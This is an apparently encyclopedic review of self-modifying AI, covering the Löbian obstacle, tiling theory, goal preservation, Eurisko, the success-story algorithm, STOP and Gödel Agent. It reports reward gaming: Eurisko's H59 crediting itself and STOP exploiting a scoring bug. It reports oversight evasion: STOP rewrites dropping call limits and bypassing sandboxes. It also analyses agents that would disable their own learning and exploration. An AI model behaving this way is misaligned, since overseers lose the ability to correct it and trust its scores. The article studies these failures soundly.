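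Comparisons of expected utility do not obviously have the permitted form, since they involve infinitely many future steps. Fallenstein and Soares assume that utility at later steps counts for less and less, by known weights, and that a computer can calculate the utility at each step. They then restate "the new action is at least as good as the fallback" as a claim about every pair of cut-off times. The claim compares the two actions' rewards up to their cut-offs, but assumes that the new action earns the maximum reward after its own cut-off. If the new action were worse, the claim would be false for some pair of cut-offs. The agent can then trust a successor's proof of such a comparison. This is an advance on the seven rewrites, though the paper still lists a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

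### How far the obstacle reaches the Gödel machine

In this model, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to rewrite itself into another suggester-verifier agent with the same fallback. Taking no action counts as rewriting itself into an identical copy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle also applies to Schmidhuber's design, because the machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that checks proofs in the same theory.

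Suppose, for example, that the machine considers a new searcher that tries proof techniques in a different order and so may find different rewrites. The machine cannot justify the switch by proving that both versions go through the same steps, as it could with a faster arithmetic subroutine. It would have to prove that whatever the new searcher proves useful will be useful, which requires the rule that Löb's theorem excludes. The machine could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable. They show that the natural argument for a redesigned successor fails, but a particular redesign might still be justified by some other proof.

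Schmidhuber's 2003 paper does not discuss Löb's theorem. The closest his laboratory came to a reply was a 2013 MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink, who was then trying to build a Gödel machine at the laboratory in consultation with MIRI, listed the theorem's implications among the "possible theoretical hurdles". He also doubted that anyone could start such a program and simply wait. He expected that people would have to spend a long time with a growing system, testing it now and then and correcting it, much as schools do with children. This accepts the objection more than it answers it, since the system would rely on human supervision for some of the assurance that Schmidhuber had expected from proof.

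In another interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein said these results were unlikely to be directly relevant to a future AI design but might lead to insights that were. A more recent paper, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), gets round the obstacle by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. For this, the system needs a reliable model of how it processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself, which the paper identifies as missing.

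### Trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this by considering agents that compare expected utilities directly, without having to prove anything first. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A property tiles if this trust preserves it from one moment to the next.

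An ordinary expected-utility maximizer does not always tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, it therefore has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

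Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for self-modification. A UDT agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in, so it pays without rewriting itself. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided that utility depends only on its outward behavior. The proof is that for every policy that rewrites the agent, another behaves identically without rewriting anything. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that has chosen all its responses in advance never has to trust a later decision.

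UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, when the observation arrives, and is closer to a real agent. But it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. It would then have a good reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem must assume that such cases do not arise. The main theorem for UDT 1.0 rests on five assumptions.

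| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a rewrite |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as behaving identically without it, given that the agent would have made the new response anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects the best choice it will make later to be worth at least as much as the best choice it can identify now |
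| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, chosen alone, is also the best in combination with its present action |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action will result |

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A rewrite would force its response to some other observation. But the agent already expects to choose a response at least as good as any a rewrite could force when it makes that observation, so it gains nothing by rewriting.

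Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge weak points. The proof assumes faith in joint argmax, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. It also needs an agent that can calculate expectations about its own expectations, which no realistic agent can do exactly. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, argues that errors in the agent's estimates can shrink to zero on average as it learns. It adds other conditions, such as independence between the agent's responses in different situations, or a requirement that the agent explore.

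A larger limitation for self-improvement is that the UDT agent already finds the best action by its own standards, so it has nothing to gain from better code. The theorem explains why such an agent would keep its way of deciding. A slow or error-prone program has good reasons to change, and the theorem doesn't show which changes it could safely accept.

### Three ways to score a changed future

An agent might also rewrite its goal. Everitt and colleagues set out to formalize an argument of Omohundro's, that an intelligent system will preserve its goals because they are more likely to come about if its future versions pursue them too. In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an outward action, and the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. It gives each option a value by adding up the expected utility of all future steps, with a discount factor γ between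 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. At step t, this sum is

E[ u(step t) + γ × u(step t+1) + γ² × u(step t+2) + … ]

The formula doesn't specify whether u is the agent's present utility function or the one it will have later. It also doesn't specify whether the expectation accounts for how a rewritten agent will behave differently. The hedonistic agent from the previous section uses the later function. The ignorant and realistic agents both use the present one, but only the realistic agent foresees how its behaviour will change.

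In a simple example, an agent sorts parcels for three days, with no discounting of future utility. Its utility for a day is the share of parcels it sorts, which is 0.8 if it works and 0 if it idles. On the first day, it can work and also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Working and idling are equally good under the new function, so we can assume the agent would idle from the second day on.

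| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 2.4 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 2.4 | 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.8 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent switches because nothing beats a score of 1. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on sorting whatever it installs, so it sees no difference. Only the realistic agent notices that the parcels would go unsorted. If the switched agent kept working anyway, the realistic agent would value both options at 2.4 and might switch, which would do no harm.

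These choices follow the general results that Everitt and colleagues proved. In the worst case, a hedonistic agent that has switched its utility function cares only about surviving, so that nobody changes the function back. The proof for the realistic agent assumes it starts with an optimal policy. The agent would not choose a successor that acted worse in some situation the agent might meet, because that would lower the value of the rewrite today. Every later policy it adopts is therefore also optimal by the original utility function.

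The earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* required a rewrite to bring a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition, so their realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, and a successor may behave badly in others.

Realistic agents therefore keep their goals, but their designers do not always want this. Designers may want an agent to keep learning its utility function from people. If the agent judges the future by its current function, it will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove the code that makes it explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

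Löb's theorem causes no trouble here because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do and always finds the best option. Their theorem is good evidence that a capable explicit maximizer would protect its goal. But it assumes that the agent has a utility function from the start, so it gives no reason to expect a program without a written utility function to acquire one.

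### When the agent makes small mistakes

Real agents do not always find the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, weaken the assumption of perfect rationality in four ways. The agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have a slightly wrong model of the environment, or discount the future too steeply. They ask how much value the agent could lose, in the worst case, after some time being free to rewrite itself.

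Only imperfect choice gets worse with time. Suppose that the agent's choices at the start are never more than ε below the best in expected discounted utility, and that each step is worth between 0 and 1. By step t, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most that any agent could earn, so the loss can grow exponentially until the agent earns nothing. This happens because the agent judges its mistakes from the present, and discounting makes distant losses look small.

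With γ = 0.9, for example, a perfect record is worth 10. Suppose the agent tolerates errors of up to ε = 0.01 and considers a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing forever. Discounted to the present, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. This is within the tolerance, so the agent may install the successor, which earns nothing from step 67 on. An agent that could not rewrite itself and kept the same tolerance at every step would still be within 0.01 of the best possible value at step 67.

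The other faults do not compound in this way. If the agent always chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, with or without self-modification. An error of 0.01 in its predicted probabilities can lose it up to about 1.65, but this limit doesn't grow either. Such an agent still chooses what is best according to its nearly correct knowledge, so it rates a bad successor as bad.

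These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time and that no human can correct it, and they do not predict that a typical agent would decline so badly. The result also matters only to people who discount the distant future less than the agent does. Designers could easily be among them, since they may add discounting only to make the calculations manageable. In that case, a proof that an agent is almost perfectly rational today gives no lasting guarantee about its successors. Setting ε to zero recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which shows how much that theorem depends on perfect rationality.

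### Rewrites that damage the ability to learn

A rewrite can also look like an improvement on the available data but leave the agent less able to learn from new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that, like a Gödel machine, changes itself only when it can prove that the change raises its utility. But this agent's utility is immediate and rests on limited evidence, such as how well the agent fits the examples it has seen. A Gödel machine with true axioms and a utility that counts all future reward would take the later harm to its learning into account.

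Their simplest example is an agent that learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labelling of ten different points, even a random one. The agent can reach that degree through increases that each seem like an improvement, but a perfect fit to ten examples then gives no indication of how it will do on the eleventh.

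The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues treat all the rules that the agent could reach through its own rewrites as one family. They prove that learning is guaranteed for any data source if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because many simple families can combine into a very flexible one.

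One proposed acceptance test has two gates. The new version must beat the old one on separate validation data, by a margin large enough to allow for chance and still leave a real gain of at least τ. It must also stay within a family of rules of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed before looking at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error rate by at least τ, which limits the number of rewrites. For example, if the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the permitted family has an error rate of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten rewrites.

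The theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent at work. An agent that loses a guarantee covering every possible source of data may also still perform well on the data it actually encounters. Large neural networks, for example, can memorize random labels, yet they often generalize well. Wang and colleagues draw a parallel with coding agents, which can add tools, memories and planning steps until they fit a visible set of tests. The parallel is plausible, but there is no agreed way to calculate the VC dimension of everything such an agent might become.

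*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the worry to safety training. Human feedback and similar corrections are also data that an agent has to learn from. If rewrites that raise the agent's utility make it less responsive to such data, people's corrections can have less and less effect.

The two-gate test works only if the agent does not modify it. An agent that could gain utility from a more flexible family would have a reason to weaken the gate that limits flexibility. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the test where the agent cannot edit it, or requiring every change to the test to pass a further test that preserves the same limit. They acknowledge that the further test would also need protection, and do not claim to have solved this regress.

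## From proofs to trials: Eurisko, the success-story algorithm and attempts to build a Gödel machine

Around 2011 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber set out to build a Gödel machine. Two years later they had a working language in which a program could inspect and change itself while it ran, but they had not finished the machine. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford, and the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber's laboratory developed in the 1990s, were older programs that worked without using proofs. They tried rewrites and kept those that seemed to help.

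### A language for programs that edit themselves

A Gödel machine has to reason about its own future computation, so it needs a way to represent it. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, used a continuation, a data structure that holds the instructions still to be run. A continuation might contain "run A, then run B, and if B returns true run C, otherwise run D". It leaves C and D unexpanded until B returns.

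With this device they restated the target theorem as a comparison of two continuations:

u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run scheduler})

The expected state of the memory shortly before time t is s, and the scheduler divides computing time between the solver and the proof searcher. As in the original theorem, both sides use the present u, which here adds up the expected reward after each instruction.

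The 2011 paper gives two ways to search for a proof. The searcher can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form, as in the original design. It can also start from a candidate, such as a standard compiler optimization, and run both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until it settles the inequality or runs out of time. The second method already resembles a trial, but the machine may switch only after showing that the inequality holds.

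Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) specifies the language. A program consists of constants, numbers and applications of one function to one argument. The numbers replace variable names by giving each value's position in a list. The interpreter, which runs the programs, stores the code, the current values and the continuation (the steps still to be run) in the same format, so a program can edit its own next steps with the functions it uses on any other data. The interpreter took about 20 nanoseconds per step on an ordinary PC of 2009. A program could interrupt itself after any step, which gave it about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself.

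The program cannot change the interpreter's basic functions. Running interpreters inside interpreters moves this limit to a lower layer but makes the program much slower. According to the 2012 chapter, some layer must still stay fixed, since no program can change the processor's instruction set. In practice, then, "any part of itself" means any part above that layer.

By the time of Steunebrink's 2013 interview with MIRI, the language had been named Sleight and had a compiler and a virtual machine that could run the solver, searcher and scheduler side by side. A process could cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved. He was still working on a description of Sleight's rules inside a Sleight program, which a proof searcher would need for its axioms. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because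 they are usually designed to reason about something that does not change, and here that would include the prover's own changing state.

### Where proof becomes impractical

At 50 million steps a second, a theorem about one minute of the machine's behavior covers three billion changes of memory. A prover can avoid checking each one if it finds a general statement about a loop, as in the factoring example. This approach suits rewrites that produce the same results faster, but these speedups tend to run out. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considers a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

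Rewrites that change what the machine does are much harder to justify. Suppose the solver is a learning algorithm that steers a robot, and the candidate rewrite makes it remember more of its past inputs. If the axioms allow for many kinds of building the robot might enter, the longer memory will help in some and waste time in others. The prover then has to compare the average performance of the old and new code across all of them, and the old code's average must account for every rewrite that its searcher might still find.

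Steunebrink and Schmidhuber point out that adding a proof searcher to an existing solver does no harm, because the searcher takes a fixed share of computing time, perhaps half, and a computer twice as fast makes up the loss. But if the searcher never finds a proof, the faster computer just runs the old solver at its original speed. According to Yampolskiy, Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson concluded that self-programming has to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable.

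### Eurisko's heuristics

Eurisko had worked by experiment thirty years earlier. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts in a subject and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each heuristic was a record with many labelled slots. Some slots held short pieces of code that tested whether the heuristic applied, others held code for what it should do, and one held its Worth, a number from 0 to 1000. Concepts had the same format, so a heuristic that could alter a spaceship design could also alter another heuristic.

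One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalize any rule that had often succeeded. Eurisko once applied it to a heuristic named H12, replacing AND with OR in the code that checked whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed that check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a condition. It gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and recorded how it did, and the one about AND and OR became permanent.

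Eurisko's heuristics originally consisted of two large blocks of Lisp code, and altering a block almost always ruined it. Over six years Lenat, and later Eurisko too, divided the blocks among more and more specialized slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. After that, a high percentage of the altered heuristics were useful. A program that tests its rewrites still needs a reasonable share of them to work, and in Eurisko that share depended on how people had arranged the code.

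Lenat also represented Eurisko's main control loop in slots so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its changes there always caused bugs. Eurisko did better with small substitutions elsewhere. It found that Lisp's fast equality test, EQ, could sometimes replace the slower EQUAL, and tried the swap throughout its own code. Most of these edits introduced bugs, but a few were improvements.

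### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known results came from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle lasting 2 to 30 minutes, and turned the differences between winner and loser into new design rules. The Worth numbers changed along the way. George Johnson recounts that the energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 after Eurisko found that enough armor made the gun useless.

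Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent had 20 large ships and lost 5 of them in the first exchange, while Eurisko lost about 15. After five exchanges the opponent had no ships left. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fast, unarmored fleet.

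Eurisko ran for about 1,300 hours, mostly at night, and each morning Lenat deleted heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victories and Eurisko about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs. Human judgment was still part of the acceptance test, so the victories are weak evidence of what Eurisko could have done unattended.

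Many of the designs exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat saw nothing wrong with this, since the aim was to win under those rules and not to learn about naval warfare.

### The heuristic that took the credit

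The same kind of search also found a loophole in Eurisko's own scoring. One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first understand what made it so good, but he eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so got credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

A heuristic in Eurisko could raise its own score without any part of the program understanding the scoring. Eurisko generated new heuristics and favored those with high Worth, which depended on a record of which heuristic had discovered what. Heuristics could write to that record, so one that changed it could score as well as one that discovered something. In the tournaments, the organizers decided who had won. Eurisko could exploit their rules but could not record itself as the winner, so it still had to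 produce a fleet that won battles.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a level that the rest of the system could not modify. Wang and colleagues suggested similar protection for their two-gate test more than forty years later, and agents built on language models have since gamed their scores in comparable ways. Protecting the score does not make every rewrite safe, though. Eurisko also created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and by luck that heuristic was among the first it deleted.

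Eurisko could thus rewrite its heuristics, its slots and much of its own code except, after H59, the protected level. It had no single acceptance test: a heuristic survived if its record and its Worth stayed good enough and Lenat did not delete it in the morning. Its goal was also spread across the simulated game, the Worth numbers and Lenat's preferences. Eurisko ranked its tasks by numerical priority but did not compute expected values from a utility function over outcomes, so it was not an explicit utility maximizer.

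### The success-story algorithm

A learner with only one life can still compare its rewards before and after a rewrite. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) bases an acceptance test on this comparison. In the paper, a learner's policy is everything the learner can modify. A self-modifying policy includes the procedure that makes the modifications. For instance, the policy might be a table of probabilities for choosing each instruction, where some instructions change the table.

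Before each change, the algorithm saves the old values, the time and the total reward so far. From time to time it checks whether the learner has collected reward faster since each surviving change than over any longer period that began at an earlier change or at the start of its life. If the surviving changes took place at times v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ, and R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, the criterion is

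R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < … < [R(t) − R(vₙ)]/(t − vₙ)

If the criterion fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change by restoring the saved values, and checks again. It stops when the inequalities hold or no changes remain.

Suppose a learner has earned 10 units of reward by step 100, when it makes change A, and 40 by step 200, when it makes change B. At step 300 its total is 60, and the algorithm runs a check.

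| Period | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 60 | 300 | 0.20 |
| Since A | 60 − 10 = 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Since B | 60 − 40 = 20 | 100 | 0.20 |

The criterion requires 0.20 < 0.25 < 0.20, which is false, so the algorithm undoes B. The remaining condition, 0.20 < 0.25, is true, so A stays for now. If the learner earned nothing more until step 600, its lifetime average (60/600) and its average since A (50/500) would both fall to 0.10, and the next check would undo A as well.

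The period since A never ends, so A also gets credit for what it leads to. If A improved the way the learner chooses later changes, the rewards from those changes would raise the average since A. The same rule can therefore be used to evaluate both changes in behavior and changes in the method of learning, much like the Gödel machine's u, except that it counts past rewards while u predicts future ones. Time spent making changes counts too, so a learner that constantly adjusts itself gets less reward per step.

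The comparison does not show why the reward rose. The program *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, from cybertronai, re-creates the 1997 work with a small maze in which the goal moves from one task to the next. If a learner made a useless change just before an easier task, its reward per step would rise and the algorithm would keep the change. The algorithm might also undo a good change made just before a harder task. It can restore the old policy but not the old state of the world, so it cannot repeat the trial under the same conditions.

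Schmidhuber and colleagues applied the test to learners with self-modifying policies and to adaptive Levin search. Like the Gödel machine's first proof searcher, adaptive Levin search tried programs in order of probability and running time. When a program solved a task, the search made that program's instructions more probable for the next task. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber later called such extensions of Levin search heuristic, suboptimal and prone to overfitting past tasks at the expense of new ones.

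The learner may rewrite its policy, including its method for changing the policy. A fixed program outside the policy applies the acceptance test, which is the chain of inequalities. The policy can influence when the test runs, but it cannot change the formula. The goal is reward from the environment, so a trick like H59's cannot alter the score as long as the learner cannot interfere with the source of the reward. The algorithm compares averages of past reward and does not require the learner to compute expected utilities, so it does not make the learner an explicit utility maximizer.

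## The first language-model agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Eurisko and the success-story learners could keep a useful rewrite once they found it, but had no good way to propose one. Ren and colleagues argue that language models made useful rewrites easier to propose. Older systems had to search through low-level instructions or raw weights, whereas a model trained on human-written code can read a program, propose a change for a stated purpose and write code that has a fair chance of running. From 2023 on, several groups had such models rewrite the scaffolds that called them.

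### STOP, an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short Python program called an improver. It takes a program to improve, a utility function that runs the program and returns a score, and a language model. The improver prompts the model for several better versions of the program, scores each one and returns the best. It works on any program that has a utility function, including its own code.

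To improve itself, it needs a utility function for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average utility of what an improver produces, which they called its meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/n) × Σ u( I(u, s, L) )

The sum runs over n tasks, each with its own utility function u and starting solution s, and L is the language model. If an improver turns five starting solutions into programs that score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its meta-utility is 0.64. In simplified form, the whole system is:

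```
seed_improver(solution, utility, model):
    candidates = several rewrites of solution, written by model
    return the candidate with the highest utility

meta_utility(improver):
    total = 0
    for each task (utility, solution):
        new_solution = improver(solution, utility, model)
        total = total + utility(new_solution)
    return total / number of tasks

improver = seed_improver
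repeat T times:
    improver = improver(improver, meta_utility, model)
```

In the last line, the current improver receives its own code as the solution and the meta-utility as the score. The outer loop installs the result without comparing it with the previous version, so a round can make the improver worse. The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves ordinary programs, not how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that an improver that is better at the first task is also better at the second. The Darwin Gödel Machine later relied on a similar assumption for coding agents.

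### Results with stronger and weaker models

The main experiment used an obscure puzzle called learning parity with noise, because solutions to better-known problems are easier to find online. Each puzzle has a hidden subset of the positions in a ten-bit string. A string is labelled 0 if those positions contain an even number of 1s, and 1 if the number is odd. For example, if the hidden positions are the first, second and fourth, the string 1011000000 has two 1s there and is labelled 0. A solution is given 100 labelled strings, a few with the wrong label, and has to predict the labels of 20 more. While the improver worked on its own code, the model was told only that the score was an average over some tasks, so it could not tailor the improver to parity.

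With a March 2023 version of GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 12% of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 started higher, at 65% to GPT-4's 61%, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's ideas for better improvers were mostly reasonable, but it implemented them too crudely or incorrectly. One of its strategies replaced random strings in the code, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the longer improver. With Mixtral, an open-weight model, scores fell more slowly because most of its edits were trivial.

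Self-rewriting therefore helped only when the underlying language model could already write a working improver. Newer systems have the same limitation. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-improvement step produced broken code when run with a small open model.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers from the parity runs, which had been through four rounds of self-improvement, and tested it unchanged on five other problems.

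| Problem | Starting solution | After seed improver | After rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The rewritten improver did better on all five tasks, so its gains were not specific to noisy parity. Since the researchers picked a good improver for this test, an average one might transfer less well.

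They also proved that the meta-utility is close to an improver's true average if the tasks are a large enough independent sample. The theorem is of little practical help here. Keeping the error below 0.1 would take more than 900,000 tasks for improvers of up to 2,000 characters from a 100-character alphabet. The experiment used five copies of one task, so the transfer results are much better evidence than the theorem.

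### The search procedures STOP wrote

The seed improver prompts the model once for a batch of candidates and selects the best. GPT-4 replaced this with various search procedures.

| Procedure | What the rewritten improver does |
|---|---|
| Beam search | Keeps the few best programs so far and asks the model to improve each |
| Genetic algorithm | Combines parts of two programs, makes small changes and keeps the highest scorers |
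| Part-by-part improvement | Splits a program into functions and rewrites them one at a time |
| Simulated annealing | Sometimes accepts a worse program, but less and less often as the search goes on |
| Temperature control | Varies the randomness of the model's output, with less randomness as the budget runs out |
| Bandit search | Divides its attempts between options that have scored well and options it has hardly tried |

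Beam search was the most common strategy. Many of the genetic algorithms could not have worked, because they changed random characters or joined two programs at an arbitrary point. The better ones used the language model to combine and change programs.

GPT-4's training data would have covered all these methods, but not all their uses with language models. The beam searches resemble Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold published in 2023, but GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Zelikman and colleagues therefore say the novelty is that known methods were applied automatically to a new problem.

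After ten rounds, one improver kept its three best programs and switched between refining them and trying more random alternatives, depending on which had recently worked. The switching first appeared in the seventh round, though later rounds tended to make smaller changes, such as storing scores to avoid computing them twice.

### How STOP's rewrites got round the rules

People wrote STOP's utility functions, which are separate from the improver's code. The improver can call these functions and read a description of their code, but a rewrite changes only the improver. STOP is closer to an explicit utility maximizer than Eurisko was, because its improver scores candidates with a written utility function and returns the one with the highest score.

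An improver could exploit flaws in its scoring function even when it could not edit the function. The first parity score divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings. Some solutions returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape and got an "accuracy" of over 1000%. For example, if 20 predictions arrive as a column instead of a row, Python's NumPy library compares each of them with all 20 answers. About half of the 400 comparisons match by chance, so the score is about 200 divided by 20, or 1000%.

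Zelikman and colleagues also had trouble maintaining limits on the number of model calls. They first wrote the limits into the seed improver, but later versions often left them out for "simplification". When nothing enforced the limits, programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those programs. The researchers then moved the limits into the utility function and the object through which the improver calls the model. At least one rewrite included an attempt to create a new object with a larger allowance.

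In a separate test, the researchers asked for 10,000 rewrites of an improver that ran generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed the sandbox in 0.42% of rewrites and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. A comment telling the model not to change the sandbox setting made no significant difference. The model's stated reasons concerned efficiency, and a search that rewards only the score does not favor keeping a precaution that slows it down. As with Eurisko's H59, a rule was safe only if it was kept where the rewrites could not change it.

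### Gödel Agent, which changes its code while running

STOP changes its improver but keeps the outer loop fixed. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove that fixed part. Despite its name, the agent doesn't prove anything about its rewrites; it changes its code, measures the result and continues from there.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search. In this system, a designer agent writes the central function of a new agent, scores the agent on validation questions, adds it to an archive and draws on the archive to write the next one. After 30 rounds, the best agent for a set of multilingual maths problems solved 53.4% of the test questions, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven human designs. But the designer itself never changes, and Hu and colleagues left improving it to future work.

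Yin and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Let π be the code that does the tasks, I the procedure that revises it, and r the score that π has just received. A design with a fixed procedure follows

π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)

Gödel Agent follows

π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

Here g is a goal in English. The procedure I now has a time index because each round may produce a new procedure. In one run, the agent improved its logs and its analysis of error messages, and added code to try several optimizations in parallel. These changes affected how it would make later changes.

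The agent does this by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs. Python looks up a function by name at each call, so if the agent assigns new code to the name `solver`, the next call to `solver` runs the new code. An ordinary loop would keep running its old instructions, so Yin and colleagues wrote the main procedure as a function that calls itself at the end of each round. The next round then uses the latest version.

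The agent can start with just four actions: reading its own code, testing its current solver, rewriting any of the code, and calling the main procedure again. It also began with tools for planning before acting, handling errors, running code and calling other models. Without error handling, its maths score dropped from 64.2% to 49.4%. Removing the tool for calling models lowered the score by only about four points, because the agent could write a replacement.

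### What Gödel Agent gained and broke

GPT-4o made the changes, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the questions. For each benchmark, Yin and colleagues ran six attempts of up to 30 rounds each on validation questions, then tested the result on separate questions.

| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompt | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
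| MGSM (maths) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search only in maths. On the other three benchmarks, their margins of error overlap. But Gödel Agent was much cheaper: a complete set of runs cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

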